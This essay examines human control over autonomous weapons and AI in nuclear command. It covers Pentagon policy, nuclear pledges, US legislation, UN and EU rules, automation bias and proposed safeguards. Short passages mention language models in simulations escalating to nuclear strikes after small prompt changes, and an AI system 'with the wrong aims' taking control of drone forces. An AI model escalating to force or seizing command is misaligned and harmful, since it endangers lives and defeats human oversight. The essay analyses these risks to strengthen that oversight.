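The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons dates from November 2012, when the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it and kept those words. Neither version requires a human in the loop. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon may build such weapons if senior officials approve.

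Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces can use it. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will break off or request instructions from an operator. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

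The directive exempts some weapons from the review, most importantly supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks by shooting at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The directive is therefore least strict when people have the least time to decide. That is reasonable for shooting down missiles, but it would be a terrible principle for nuclear retaliation.

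The directive does not apply to mines, although a mine with a tripwire is about the simplest weapon that fires without a human decision. It also binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 version, including the words about human judgement. One can argue for leaving those words vague, because a ship's last defence against a missile calls for a different amount of judgement than bombing a building. But a standard that depends entirely on the circumstances is hard to break, and outsiders can rarely show that a commander has broken it.

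### Approving, supervising and being able to stop

People use "human control" for at least three arrangements, which differ most in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the person has to do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | Choose the target or agree to the attack | The weapon does not fire |
| Supervising | Watch the weapon and step in before it does unacceptable damage | The weapon fires |
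| Being able to stop | Notice that something is wrong and switch the weapon off | The weapon carries on, perhaps with nobody watching |

*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) matches the Pentagon's categories to common phrases, with a person "in the loop" of a "semi-autonomous" weapon and "on the loop" of an "operator-supervised" one. A semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, rank them and choose when to fire, as long as an operator has selected the specific target or group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft. "Any tank of this model" is not specific enough. BOMARC, a nuclear-capable missile, would have counted as semi-autonomous because an officer picked the bomber that SAGE steered it towards.

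If a weapon needs an operator's approval to attack, an operator who fails to respond in time therefore stops the attack, much as bombers under positive control turned back if they received no order to proceed. If the operator only supervises the weapon, the same failure lets the attack go ahead. An off switch protects even less because, as Wiener argued, it is useless to someone who cannot tell in time that the machine has gone wrong.

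### What the nuclear powers have promised

In the summer of 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep human control over nuclear decisions, and the US Nuclear Posture Review repeated the promise that October. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a similar but not identical commitment, agreeing that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

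| Text | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Every action critical to informing the president's decision or carrying it out | Policy, which a later administration can change |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement, with no means of checking |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a law |
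| US Senate committee's defence bill, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Draft |

The 2022 wording is by far the broadest, because "informing" a decision includes the warning and advice that come before it. A strict reading would require a person between a missile-warning program and the president. The statement with China doesn't mention warning or advice, so either country could let a program assess an attack, rank the possible responses and recommend one, and still comply if a leader then approved it.

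Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's agreement a valuable first step and think much work remains. Checking the promise would be very hard because, from outside, an order a leader has thought about for ten minutes looks the same as one a computer has sent.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution is not binding. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States was willing to promise human control in its own words.

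Promises of human control may be unnecessary. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no leader would want to give away the decision to launch. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", so a president who proposed it would not last long in office. Authoritarian leaders are even more reluctant to share power, and in China only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can authorise a launch.

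The history partly supports this, since Soviet leaders reportedly refused a version of Perimeter with no crew. But Eisenhower delegated part of the decision to people he trusted because he feared an attack would kill him before he could act. A leader with the same fear and a more capable machine might be willing to delegate to the machine. The argument also covers only the final order, and a leader who keeps control of that order can still depend on a computer for everything he knows about the attack.

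### Washington: new rules and a new command

American rules for other weapons were changing quickly in 2026. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon took what *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang 2026) calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

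On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that the new version should cover software as well as drones and missiles. A program that combines reports from many sensors, assigns targets and directs when drones strike can select and attack targets in the sense the directive describes, even though it runs only on a server. This is a good point, and SAGE was an early example of software directing weapons from a distance.

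The paper is less consistent about how far such weapons have developed. It says that nobody has fielded an unmanned weapon that is autonomous from start to finish, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. It also recommends that the United States adopt such weapons faster, so its wider definition is meant to organise autonomous warfare rather than restrain it.

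The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for the 2027 fiscal year, finished on 10 June, would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly explain the phrase. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, end an attack and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how weapons selected their targets and a central register of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a ban that members of both parties proposed in 2023. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting.

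According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill still does not describe what human judgement would look like. Liang notes as another weakness that the office that would have to test the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The House committee's shorter draft leaves more to the Pentagon, but it also covers AI systems that only give advice, which most of the other rules do not. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the draft's provision on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force. Liang thought it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

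Meanwhile the Pentagon was preparing to use far more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. A new unified command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. Because nobody can approve a thousand attacks at once, operators who each control more weapons will tend to supervise attacks rather than approve each one,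 whatever the directive requires.

### Geneva and Brussels

Most countries want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In autumn 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But the negotiations are taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any party can block a text by objecting.

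A week of talks there ended on 21 November with an agreement only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026. CNA's article of the same title (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says the text leaves open whether any future rules would be binding.

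The European Union does have a binding rule, the AI Act, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that sort job applicants or help the police. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and suppliers must help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, much like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

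These duties were to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act is the most detailed law on human oversight, but it covers uses such as hiring software and excludes military systems.

### A false report about a ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. Officers believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme because of a report by an intelligence analyst who had used AI. The report was "entirely false". Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that military aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the mistake. One of CNN's sources thought the mistake had almost started a war.

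Every rule described so far would have allowed this, because a person wrote the report, other people believed it, and people would have given the order to board. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers have always left out the uncertainty behind their reports. AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for anyone to see where the information came from.

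Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and to overlook problems it has not flagged. That may be right, but CNN did not establish how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. The analyst might have checked nothing, or checked against a source that was also wrong. The time needed to reach a ship probably prevented harm. The false report had to go undetected for hours or days to cause harm, whereas a false missile warning could do so within a few minutes.

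### Why a better machine may not mean fewer mistakes

Automation bias can cancel out an improvement in a machine's accuracy. Suppose a program recommends targets and 10 per cent of its recommendations are wrong. Officers who expect errors check carefully and catch 80 per cent of them, so 2 per cent of all recommendations lead to mistaken strikes. Engineers then reduce the program's error rate to 2 per cent. The officers now find mistakes so rarely that they stop checking and approve everything, and 2 per cent of recommendations still lead to mistaken strikes.

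The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that soldiers in the early part of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected members of Hamas, even though the system was wrong in as many as 10 per cent of cases.

Speed makes checking harder still. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran in February 2026, with the help of Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. One officer checking them all in turn, around the clock, would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams dividing the work would have had almost half an hour per target. Planners had probably studied many of the targets beforehand, so these figures do not show that anyone was careless, but the number of people checking matters as much as the rule requiring a human check.

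One of those strikes hit an elementary school in Minab. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The cause is disputed. Keating thinks it was probably outdated data, and other press accounts also cite ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, but it changed the system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. If outdated data was the cause, human approval based on the same data would not have prevented the strike.

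### Advice and the president's few minutes

A president has less time to decide than a targeting officer and no practice. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders might have days or weeks to consider using nuclear weapons in some crises, but only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning. It distinguishes the president's authority over the weapons from the communications and computers that support it. The promises of 2022 and 2024 mostly concern that authority, although AI is being introduced in the computers.

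It is unclear how far AI has entered nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to interpret vast streams of data. Three months later, Scharre and Depp wrote that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence and office work, though the Pentagon was using it to protect nuclear communications from cyberattack. These accounts can both be true, because a command can depend on AI to interpret intelligence without using it in the nuclear chain of command, although the intelligence eventually reaches the people in that chain.

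Advice can settle a decision even when a person keeps the right to make it. A program that gives a president three options has already excluded the others, and one that puts the chance of attack at 90 per cent largely determines the decision. The simulations with language models add a further worry, because changes in wording that would hardly matter to a human reader moved some models from restraint to a nuclear strike. Wiener expected the official who pushed the button to find comfort in a device that looked objective. The rule of human control does not prevent this, and might even encourage it by having a person formally approve the machine's choice.

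### The case for AI in warning systems

Keeping AI out of missile warning would also have a drawback, since the older equipment registered the Moon as an attack. Agahi describes software that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. According to Agahi, other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or flag a sensor that is behaving oddly and may be broken.

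In the earlier example of a warning system, software that removed nine out of ten false alarms would raise the chance that an alarm meant an attack from 0.4 to about 3.5 per cent. That figure would hardly change if the software also threw out one real attack in a hundred. Officers would benefit by having fewer alarms to deal with and better reason to take each one seriously. But missing one attack in a hundred would matter a good deal to a government that relied on launching before its missiles were hit, an example of the old conflict between "always" and "never".

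But a program that learns from past launches and past false alarms will be best at recognizing false alarms that have already happened. Nobody could have trained one on radar returns from a moonrise over Thule before the radar there existed. It would also have missed the 1980 failure, because the sensors were working correctly and the fault was in the equipment that passed on their data.

Combining all the sensors in one program could do harm, because it would remove the independent check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If one program processes every source and shows the result on every screen, the screens will agree because they share the program. Warning officers would be safer seeing an AI assessment alongside the raw data than seeing the data only through AI. Agahi has a different reservation, which is that a program may detect a launch correctly but lack the political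 and military context to tell whether it is a threat.

### Making human control workable

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in the November issue of *Arms Control Today*, argues that agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into working safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists the importance of people first among five principles for governments that add AI to their nuclear forces. Finding out whether people are in fact in control is harder than stating these principles.

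The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* proposes regular, independent reviews of everything that might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it, points out that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand AI. She also doubts that reviewers can still assume a system will behave as intended or can be tested adequately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends a standard assessment before AI enters nuclear command systems, with stricter oversight where a failure could escalate a crisis.

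The Fletcher committee's review of Minuteman, after which the Air Force changed the design, is a good precedent for a review of AI. It worked because the committee was independent, saw the wiring and reported while the design could still be changed. A review of AI would need the same access to software, most of which belongs to private companies.

Reviewers could also measure automation bias instead of warning about it. They might insert false recommendations into exercises and count how many the officers catch, then repeat the test with half the time to decide. If officers approve nearly everything, a government would learn before a crisis that human approval is a formality. The exercises would have to run on separate computers to avoid a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm.

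*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, deals with conventional forces. Torges observes that officers and soldiers can question a reckless order, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. Drones that obey perfectly do not provide this check. As drones replace people, first at the front and then in headquarters, fewer and fewer people control the force. One hacker, one general planning a coup or one AI system with the wrong aims could then take control of a large part of an army.

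Since nuclear states have long had enormous force in a few hands, Torges suggests borrowing three of their safeguards:

- *Integrity of command* means that weapons act only on genuine orders, which they check by cryptographic codes. The locks on NATO's weapons had a similar purpose.
- *Containment* limits how much of the force any one person or computer can reach, and avoids a weakness that all of it shares.
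- *Soundness of command* is a check on the order itself. More than one party must agree to commit the force, or those further down may refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Containment is the easiest to put into figures. If one control centre runs every drone and has a 1 per cent chance a year of falling to an attacker, the chance of losing everything is also 1 per cent a year. With ten such centres, the chance of losing at least one rises to almost 10 per cent, but losing all ten at once is next to impossible if they fail independently. If all ten run the same AI model, a single flaw could expose them all, and the chance of losing everything is roughly the chance that an attacker finds such a flaw. Strategic Air Command's telephone lines had the same kind of hidden weakness in November 1961.

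Torges expects armed forces to adopt the first two safeguards willingly, because they protect the commander's control, and to resist the third, because it limits the commander. The nuclear record supports that prediction. The United States never applied the third safeguard, the one Torges most needs to borrow, to the president. Two officers have to turn the switches in a Minuteman control centre, but the president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear attack.

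The comparison is also limited by how often the weapons are used. Nuclear weapons can stay locked because nobody has used one in war since 1945, but armies use drones every day, and the drones would lose some of their value if orders had to wait for a second approval. The check might make sense only for orders that commit a large part of the force at once or send it against the country's own government. These are the orders Torges fears, and they are rare enough that a delay would be tolerable.
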